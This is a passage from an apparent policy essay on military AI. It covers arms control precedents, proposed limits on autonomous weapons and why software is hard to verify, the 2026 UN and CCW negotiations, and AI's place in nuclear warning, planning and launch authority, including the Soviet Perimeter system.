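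The objection is partly right, and the treaty on anti-personnel mines supports it. More than 160 states joined after 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, have since withdrawn because they decided they might need mines.

It does not explain every case, though. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, although both had spent heavily on them and considered them useful. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

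States do not always adopt useful weapons. Rivals have given up weapons they wanted when each got something in return and could check that the other was complying. But such agreements are rare, and a new threat can end them. A weapon's value can also change, as it did with bombing, so states may eventually give up more by limiting an AI system than they seem to today.

### Three possible limits on AI

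Scharre and his colleague Megan Lamberth set out conditions for successful arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a CNAS report. States must first want the limit, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they find it. The limit must also be workable, which is more likely if it is clear, states can control the people who have to obey it, other states can verify compliance, and few states need to agree. Scharre and Lamberth think that limits on military AI will be hard to achieve but not impossible.

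A ban on autonomous attacks against people would prohibit the use of military AI that provokes the most horror. The Pope and the leaders of the UN and the Red Cross have all warned about autonomous weapons. An army that accepted the ban could still attack soldiers with piloted drones, so it would give up less than under a ban on all autonomous weapons. But the sacrifice is growing as jamming cuts more pilots off from their drones. It is also unclear whether the ban would apply when a weapon built to find vehicles kills the people inside them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Read broadly, that wording would cover most autonomous weapons that armies want, and they would be much less likely to accept it.

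AI targeting software fails nearly all the conditions. It is valuable, and it causes less revulsion than a killer robot because a person still orders the strike. No clear line separates it from software for ordinary military work, since Maven is also a map, a database and a planning tool. States could instead require a person to check each target. That rule is clearer, but an outsider could not tell whether an officer had studied a target for ten minutes or clicked "accept" after two seconds.

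A limit on computing resources is the easiest of the three to verify. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few companies make, and the limit can be expressed as a number. But governments want the same data centres for their economies and don't find them abhorrent. The limit would also not cover most of today's military AI, such as the small models that guide Ukrainian drones.

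A fixed limit on computing power also weakens with time. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. States would have to keep lowering the limit to get the same effect. Such a limit makes most sense for states that fear a rival getting far ahead in frontier models, and does little for those that fear drones.

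### Why software is hard to inspect

A drone that needs a pilot and one that picks its own targets can look identical from the outside. Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and has secretly put banned software on 1,000 of them. Inspectors who examine 30 at random have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all 30 are clean is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. But if the state keeps the software on a server and installs it just before a war, inspectors who examine all 10,000 drones beforehand will find nothing.

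Reading a weapon's code would not solve the problem of verifying compliance. Few states would show the code to a rival, which could use it to learn how to deceive the weapon. Even the developers of a neural network often can't predict what it will do in a new situation. Dual use also makes verification harder, because software that finds people in rubble after an earthquake can also find them in a trench. And it is harder to confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a program than that it has destroyed a missile.

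States do have partial substitutes. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that others can see, including a machine's physical features, its behaviour and the computing hardware behind it, or accepting intrusive inspections. A treaty could, for example, ban armed drones too small to carry anything but an antipersonnel explosive. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. A similar agreement could require autonomous ships to keep a certain distance from a rival's vessels, and each side could check compliance by radar.

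Weapons could also carry tamper-resistant recorders that log who approved an attack and which software version was running. Investigators could then compare that version with one the state had registered. The recorders would help most after a disputed strike, provided the state agreed to hand them over. None of these methods would catch every determined cheat. They could still be good enough for a limit that a state would gain little by breaking, such as a minimum distance between ships, but probably not for a ban on something that could decide a war.

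### The votes at the United Nations

Most governments say they want international rules. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, in December 2024 to call for new consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed another resolution by 156 to 5 in November 2025.

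On 29 October 2026 the committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge states to "advance to negotiations". The United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in voting against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). These five include two of the states whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover. Such resolutions are not binding, and a state with no autonomous weapons gives up little by voting for one.

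### The talks in Geneva

The negotiations that the Assembly wants would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with separate protocols for different kinds of weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, complained that a handful of military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to stop treaty talks.

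In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

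The American position hardened during 2026. In early September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft. The next day, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026).

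States in the UN talks on AI weapons reached agreement partly by removing safeguards. American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text behind closed doors on the last day, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by 谭 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and users to consider ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the removal of a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI. Some of these passages resembled the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which suggests that the United States objected less to the safeguards themselves than to other states having a say in them.

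### The 2026 review conference

The members met again from 16 November to decide what to do next. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres asked them for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed that they negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Most members supported this early in the week.

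*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft's wording weakened. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions but might not be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the result is not in dispute.

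Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and that the members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

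### The reasons governments give

The United States argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that voluntary guidelines would be enough. It had proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and Le Poidevin lists India and Turkey among the states that prefer guidelines. Russia makes the same legal argument and adds that any rules must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

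Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and their supporters argue that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them, according to Jurist. Britain, France and Germany took a middle position and proposed negotiations that left open whether the result would be legally binding.

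Both sides accept that an army may not attack civilians deliberately or indiscriminately, whatever weapon it uses. Their legal disagreement is only about whether a commander can obey that rule with a weapon whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The American argument would be stronger if states published how they test such weapons, because outsiders could then judge whether the existing law was working.

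China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that states should first agree on what they were regulating, and should prohibit only "unacceptable" weapons. It listed several features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn to act in ways their users did not expect. As with some earlier bans, few armies would want the weapons this one covered, so it would restrict China very little.

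### The summit in A Coruña

States have also tried voluntary principles. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. The United States and China endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the next declaration, in Seoul in 2024.

At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text whose 20 principles included human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since none wanted to restrict itself more than its adversaries did.

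The fall from about 60 signatures to 35 is a bad sign for agreement, because the principles were not binding and states could have signed without giving up any systems. Fear of falling behind cannot fully explain why states refused to sign something so weak. Some delegates blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies. If they were right, the fall was partly due to that year's politics.

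### A treaty without the great powers

States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. A majority could adopt it without Russian or American consent. Such a treaty can influence even states that don't join. The United States never joined the mine ban, but it laid almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

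That restraint was easy for a country that was not defending itself against an invasion. In 2024 the United States gave anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the ban but was fighting Russia, which had not. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem, since Ukraine and its neighbours are unlikely to give up weapons that Russia is already testing over Kyiv.

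## AI in nuclear warning, planning and communications

No treaty limits AI in nuclear forces, so each nuclear-armed state decides how much to use. That decision covers more than who may order a launch, because nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of all the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) sums up the purpose of NC3 as "always" and "never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must be able to use them without that order.

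Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command:

- **Force management:** assigning, training, maintaining and supplying the forces
- **Planning:** preparing and changing plans for using nuclear weapons
- **Situation monitoring:** collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and events, including signs of an attack
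- **Decision-making:** reviewing the situation and consulting on whether to use the weapons
- **Force direction:** carrying out the decision, which can also mean disabling or destroying weapons

The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI will enter NC3 without saying which part.

### Maintenance, crews and war plans

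AI is easiest to accept in force management, which includes predictive maintenance of missiles and bombers. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wants similar tools to plan upgrades and prevent breakdowns in communications, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, suggests using AI to help screen people who work with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously checks them for signs of unreliability, such as money troubles, drug use or security violations. AI could go through the incoming records and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help recognise people at the door of a weapons store by the way they walk. A mistaken flag might keep a reliable officer off duty for a few days. Missing an unreliable one would be more serious,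 though the existing checks could remain in place.

In planning, AI could find the cruise-missile route most likely to get past air defences. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, mainly wanted AI to make planning faster. In November 2024 he said he would rather take a couple of minutes than a couple of hours to give a president options for carrying out a decision.

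The risk of using AI in nuclear planning depends on what the software contributes to the plan. Engineers have time before a war to check a route against maps and radar ranges. But experts at a February 2025 workshop put planning among the riskier uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). A plan also needs data on the enemy's capabilities and likely behaviour, some of which is theoretical. No model has data from a war between nuclear powers, so AI may only speed up guesses about how one would unfold.

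### Warning systems that already rely on software

Nuclear warning has depended on automation since the 1950s. Hays describes how SAGE, a network of large computers, turned radar data into tracks of approaching bombers. Later radars automatically filtered out clutter to find missiles, and from 1970 satellites detected the heat of missile exhausts.

Newer tools combine more data. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent, uses a program called Pathfinder to merge information from more than 300 sensors that used to sit in separate systems. Agahi (2026) adds in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses each object's speed, shape and altitude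 to weed out false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect that a sensor is failing.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software that combines video, radar, satellite images and secret intelligence reports to identify missile and space threats. It wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst or straight into an automated process. Peck describes this as a missile-defence project and does not mention nuclear command, but both depend on detecting incoming missiles.

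Experts disagree about how much AI is already in use. Lin wrote in 2025 that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Yet participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop said that AI was already used in early warning and signal processing. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as AI, since the workshop included older programs that follow written rules. There is much less public evidence of machine learning in nuclear warning, and most of it concerns prototypes and plans.

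### Advice for a president and orders for the forces

If American sensors detect a possible attack, officers and officials join a series of conference calls that can end with the president. Intercontinental missiles may leave only 15 to 30 minutes, and missiles from a nearby submarine only a few. Hays suggests that AI could run a kind of war game during the crisis, simulating how an adversary would react to each American move. AI could also confirm or rule out a warning sooner, which would leave more time to talk.

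Workshop participants worried that a president might not get to use the time AI saves. If software cuts the time for checking a warning from eight minutes to two, the president has six more minutes to decide, but advisers who receive a confident answer early may also press for an early decision. Other measures, such as changes of doctrine, can also gain time, but the participants knew of no American guidance for comparing them with AI.

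Force direction begins when a president gives an order. Officers turn the order into a short coded message and send it by satellite, by radio and from aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a conference in 2025 that AI should find the fastest and safest path for such messages, because no human operator could tell which of 100 routes an enemy had compromised.

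The benefit of choosing routes may be smaller than it sounds, because American forces already send launch orders over several routes at once and don't have to pick the best one. It would help more with longer messages and two-way conversations. It could also do harm. Hays lists as a medium risk that software rearranging the network might accidentally exclude people who should be part of a decision. Some delays in force direction are deliberate. The electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons slow the process to give people a last chance to catch a mistake.

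### Why nuclear uses have a low priority

Neuman said that if the United States did not consider AI for nuclear command, "then we're going to lose". A year later, in June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. They named cybersecurity for NC3 as one area where work continued.

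That exception makes sense because a rival with AI that can break into hardened networks, as OpenAI's models did in the British test, gives defenders a strong reason to use AI too. Neuman's warning is less convincing for the rest of the nuclear system. To deter an attack, a state needs weapons and communications that will survive it, but it doesn't need to plan faster than its rival.

Old equipment is one cause of the slow pace. Many NC3 components use analogue technology that engineers are only now replacing. Workshop participants said that much of the American system was not modern enough to run AI in operations. This obstacle will shrink as modernisation proceeds, and designers' current choices will determine how easily officials can add AI later.

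Certification is likely to remain difficult for longer. According to Mishra and Reiner, planners have preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A conventional program can be built to always give the same output for the same input, and an inspector can read its rules. A large neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can read as rules, so testers must rely mainly on running it and checking its outputs.

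Digital systems also give hackers more ways in than the analogue ones they replace, and an enemy could corrupt the data a model learns from. Secrecy makes both problems harder to fix. Cotton told Congress in 2025 that Strategic Command needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification. Hays writes that excessive secrecy and companies' ownership of their code hinder independent checks.

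Workshop participants with government experience said that people who work in NC3 are also unwilling to take risks with it. This caution is sensible in a job where success means that nothing happens. Some participants thought that senior leaders were more open to AI than their staff, so those leaders could change the culture.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that AI was being integrated into nuclear weapons systems without the safeguards needed to manage it. This is compatible with Scharre and Depp's judgment that such integration is a low priority, because a department can still add AI a little at a time. Small additions may get less scrutiny than a large programme would.

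### What outsiders know about Russia, China and others

The American evidence is patchy, but it includes testimony to Congress, contracts and on-the-record statements by officers. Evidence about working systems elsewhere is much thinner. For China, the study of public procurement requests found none seeking AI for nuclear decisions. Outsiders have little reliable detail on whether Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea use machine learning in nuclear warning or planning.

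Nobody has publicly shown that a rival gains anything from AI in its nuclear command, which weakens the argument that rivals leave the United States no choice but to adopt it. Fears of a missile gap at least began with a real Soviet missile test. The lack of evidence is also worrying. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that states would assume the worst, such as that an adversary had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. A government that believed this might build faster systems of its own.

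### Lin's five principles

Lin proposes five principles for governments deciding where AI belongs in their nuclear forces:

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command.
2. The risks of AI depend on the rest of a country's nuclear posture, meaning its weapons, doctrine and command arrangements.
3. States are very unlikely to agree on acceptable limits to AI that threatens each other's nuclear forces, because nobody could verify them.
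4. Each state can reduce the risks from its own use of AI.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to keep unreliable people away from the weapons.

The first principle requires more than having a person make the final decision. Lin imagines software that handles every step from processing the sensor data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader would still decide, but would know only what the software had reported.

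The second principle matters most to whether fast AI is needed at all. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, so a state that relies on them may plan to launch on warning, before the attacker's missiles arrive. A state that relies on hidden submarines can wait to see whether a warning is real. Removing silo-based missiles could therefore reduce the danger of a false alarm more than better software would. The pressure for quick machine analysis thus comes partly from earlier choices about weapons. Lin does not say whether the United States should remove its silo-based missiles.

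For the fourth principle, he gives six conditions that make a use less risky. The examples in this table are partly his and partly illustrations of his conditions:

| Condition | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Predicting when a part will fail | Recommending what to do in a crisis |
| Businesses do something similar | Maintenance, staff vetting | Judging whether an attack has begun |
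| People have time to review the output | Choosing targets in peacetime | Choosing targets during an attack |
| The right answer is known | Finding the best route | Working out what an enemy intends |
| The system works without the AI | A second opinion on sensor data | The only path for sensor data |
| Something can limit the damage | A separate system that can catch the error | No independent safeguard |

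Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, but says the conditions can't be measured on a common scale. Counting how many a use meets could therefore mislead. For example, an early-warning model might be easy to switch off and have independent sensors to check it, but its worst mistake would matter more than all maintenance errors combined.

### How often an alarm would be right

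Early warning is especially difficult because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the chance of a real attack in any one assessment is one in a million. The system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 assessments when there is no attack.

A billion assessments would then include 1,000 real attacks, and the system would detect 999 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so 999 of about 10,999 alarms, or roughly 9 per cent, would be correct. This share is low because real attacks are even rarer than the system's mistakes.

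| Chance of attack | False-alarm rate | True alarms per billion assessments | False alarms per billion | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 999 | About 10,000 | About 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 999 | About 1,000 | About 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 999,000 | About 10,000 | About 99% |

Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the share of correct alarms only to about half. The last row might describe a severe crisis, in which alarms from the same system, with the same error rate, deserve far more trust. How much to believe an alarm therefore depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which is a political judgment and not something radar can measure. A leader who overestimates the danger in a crisis could mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

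Testers would also struggle to prove that a system had reached the lower error rate. They would need about three million independent trials without a single false alarm to say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below one in a million. A system with a rate of exactly one in a million would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing that test (0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05).

Running about three million trials at 1,000 a day would take more than eight years. A simulator could run them much faster, but simulated trials all depend on its developers' assumptions, so they are not fully independent and may all omit the same unexpected event. Each substantially new model would also need new tests. To finish within the 30 days that Hegseth's strategy allows for adopting a frontier model, testers would have to run 100,000 trials a day.

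### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, someone at NORAD loaded a training tape into a working warning computer, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

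AI would probably have helped more in some of these cases than in others. Software that checks for equipment faults might have detected the faulty chip in 1980. A model trained on reflected sunlight might have recognised it in 1983, but the warning system was new and its designers had not prepared it for those conditions.

Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 exercise tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. This is right if the AI receives only the data on the tape. But the error had not reached the individual radar stations, and the United States was protected because officers checked with them and found the contradiction. An AI that could query each station separately might have found it too.

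After the American false alarms, the Pentagon issued guidance calling for two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and heat-sensing satellites. With the invented figures, if two independent systems each raise a false alarm once in 100,000 assessments, both will do so at once only about once in ten billion. More than 99.9 per cent of the alarms that both systems raise would then be correct.

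But if the radar and satellite data pass through one AI model, and a flaw in it makes both falsely appear to show an attack once in every million assessments, only about half of the double alarms would be right. Merging data from hundreds of sensors can improve each assessment while removing the independence that allows one assessment to check another.

### How AI can reach a leader from outside the nuclear system

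AI could influence a nuclear decision even if a government kept every AI model out of NC3. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, gives the fullest account of how this could happen.

Suppose a vision model labels several trucks near a rival's base as mobile missile launchers. An analyst includes them in a report, a language model summarises the report for a headquarters, and an adviser mentions the summary to the president. By then, nobody may remember that software labelled the trucks. If three agencies used the same model's labels, the president may also mistake their reports for three independent confirmations. Shanahan worries that leaders won't know that AI has shaped their view, and that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask.

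Agahi cites the Minab school strike as a warning against trusting AI assessments unchecked, although AI's role there is unproven.

AI in conventional forces could also raise the risk of nuclear war by alarming an adversary. Lin describes an AI with permission to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the country that loses them may think a nuclear attack is coming. AI that could find hidden submarines would be worse, because a state that feared losing its means of retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

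Shanahan calls indirect integration of AI "all but certain". He is very probably right about any state whose intelligence services and conventional forces use AI widely, if he means that AI somewhere affects what leaders believe. But AI can influence leaders without nuclear forces relying on it, and a state can pay to keep those forces able to work without AI.

### What separation would cost

Complete separation would mean dedicated satellites, radars, networks and analysts for nuclear warning. Duplicating the satellites alone would probably cost billions of dollars. The one clear benefit is that an enemy could attack satellites used in a conventional war without also disabling nuclear warning. But a president cut off from ordinary intelligence might miss a report showing that a warning was false.

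A cheaper method is to keep a small team that works from original sensor data without AI. Staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so a ten-seat team would need about 50. They could not read everything, and Cotton complained that terabytes of data would go unused without AI. But the team could still check the few claims on which a nuclear decision would depend, such as whether a radar had really detected a missile.

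Labels would be even easier to introduce. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which would help reveal when several reports share one source. A label that said only that AI was used would become less useful as AI spread, because it would appear on nearly every report and give readers no reason to doubt one more than another. To stay useful, the label would have to identify the model and the original data.

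Finding and reading the original data to check the software's output may take an analyst several minutes, and a president facing missiles from a nearby submarine may not have that long. A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate can wait for the check, but one that plans to launch on warning may have to act on the output before anyone has checked it.

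## Whether leaders will keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Ordering a launch is a separate act from checking a warning. Launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, belongs to very few people. The American president can give the order without anyone's agreement. In China, the authority rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Governments promise to keep the launch decision in human hands more often than any other military task.

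### The case for expecting human control to last

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America who writes about military technology, gives reasons to believe them in a June 2026 commentary for AI Frontiers. He argues that political leaders, and dictators above all, won't surrender the most important decision they could ever face. Handing it to an AI would save little time, because nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have mostly picked beforehand. Nobody could train an AI properly for the job, since there has been no war between nuclear powers to learn from, and an enemy might feed it false data. Voters would also turn on any leader who proposed giving an AI the decision. He points to the 9,000 Chinese requests for AI, none of which, he says, concerned nuclear decisions. Singer concludes that no government is likely to delegate the decision to launch, now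 or later.

His claim about leaders is persuasive as long as they expect to be alive and in contact with their forces. They have been readier to share launch authority when they feared being killed or cut off. In the 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from the president. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Both arrangements pass the decision to people rather than machines, but they show that leaders will give it up in advance for situations, such as their own death, in which they could not make it themselves.

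A leader can also keep launch authority and automate the work of everyone below. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists among China's senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal ones. The suggestion is not specific to nuclear forces, but the motive could apply there, since China removed the commanders of its missile force in 2023. Automation would give such a leader more power and leave fewer people able to question a warning, as Petrov did in 1983, or to refuse an order.

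Singer is right that nuclear war doesn't need the rapid cycle of finding and hitting targets that Maven supports. But choosing targets in advance doesn't relieve the time pressure on leaders, because enemy missiles may destroy their weapons or kill them before they can order a launch.

The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a model that has to judge whether to start a nuclear war. It is less of an obstacle to automatic retaliation, which a simple rule can trigger without training data. The shortage may also have more effect on which kind of AI a state uses than on whether it uses any. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that the shortage pushes developers towards language models, whose advice under pressure many experts doubt.

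Public anger can restrain a government only if the public knows what the government is doing. Singer cites a finding that just 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". A president who openly proposed an automated launch would probably face an outcry. But Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret for about four decades, and Soviet citizens had no say in the system their leaders built in the 1980s.

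### What 9,000 procurement requests can show

Singer's figure for Chinese requests comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers gathered AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, using keywords and a language model to pick them out of a larger set. The model also translated the requests, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves.

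The study does not discuss nuclear decisions, so the statement that none of the requests concerned them is Singer's own. It may well be true, but these records are poor evidence for it. They are unclassified and include no major weapons. Many are for small projects, often due within three to six months, and they are aimed especially at companies that have not worked with the military before. A government that wanted to automate its nuclear command would be very unlikely to advertise for help this way.

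Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has such a project, and a 1 per cent chance that a real one would appear in public requests. Finding no trace of one there should lower their estimate only from 20 per cent to about 19.8 per cent.

The requests are more relevant to how AI could influence a leader who keeps launch authority. Some are for software that forecasts international events to support strategic decisions, and others are for better ways to detect submarines. According to Probasco and colleagues, the Chinese military sees decision aids partly as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. Chinese specialists also debate the benefits and risks of AI in nuclear forces, and a policy brief by Yuan (2026) reviews these debates.

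### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

The main counterexample to Singer's argument is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put on duty in 1985 and which Westerners often call the Dead Hand. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it. By their accounts it worked in five steps:

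1. During a crisis, the high command switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, shaking, pressure and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they found them, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. Working links meant that someone was alive to decide, so nothing more happened.
4. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
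5. The officers could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

The system was designed to automatically detect an attack, check whether the leaders were alive and relay the launch order. People still had to activate it, and duty officers staffed the bunker. According to Yarynich, Soviet designers considered a version without these officers, but their superiors rejected it.

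It is unclear how much those officers would have decided for themselves. They would have been junior, cut off from the outside world, and under instructions to fire once the conditions were met. Some Western accounts say the system could also run with no one in the bunker, but nobody has confirmed this. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Its current design is secret, including whether it uses any AI.

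The two automatic tests also gave less protection than they seem to, because one event could satisfy both. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, accidental or terrorist, might have set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff. If the system had been on, only the officers could then have prevented a full retaliation.

Yarynich nevertheless defended Perimeter as a safeguard against haste. He argued that a leader who knew retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on an unconfirmed warning, and could wait to see whether missiles landed. This argument is reasonable, and it makes automation more tempting than Singer allows, because even a cautious leader might want it. Perimeter would have deterred the Americans better if the Soviet government had told them about it.

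Perimeter is evidence both for and against Singer's view. A superpower's leaders were willing to let machines judge whether they were dead and, if so, pass on launch authority. But they chose not to automate the launch fully, although they could have. Perimeter apparently needed only what Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls a rules-based system, not a neural network. Governments have therefore been able to automate a launch for about 40 years, and a lack of better AI is not what has stopped them.

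### Short warning and small arsenals

Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they feared a strike that would kill them. From 1983 the United States based Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these could reach Moscow in less than ten minutes.

Singer himself points to a modern source of this pressure, hypersonic glide weapons. They manoeuvre around radars and get much closer before defenders detect them, which he says cuts the time for a decision to under ten minutes. The loss of time is probably smaller for a state with satellites that can see the launch than for one that relies on ground radar, although the weapon's path may still hide its target.

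India and Pakistan are so close that each would have only a few minutes' warning of the other's missiles, even without new technology. Su and colleagues add that a state afraid of falling behind in AI may decide to launch on warning, or automate more of its nuclear forces, to make sure it can still retaliate.

A small arsenal makes such fears worse. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others. A state with 600 weapons would have about 30 left on average. A state with 50 would have two or three left on average, and about an 8 per cent chance of having none.

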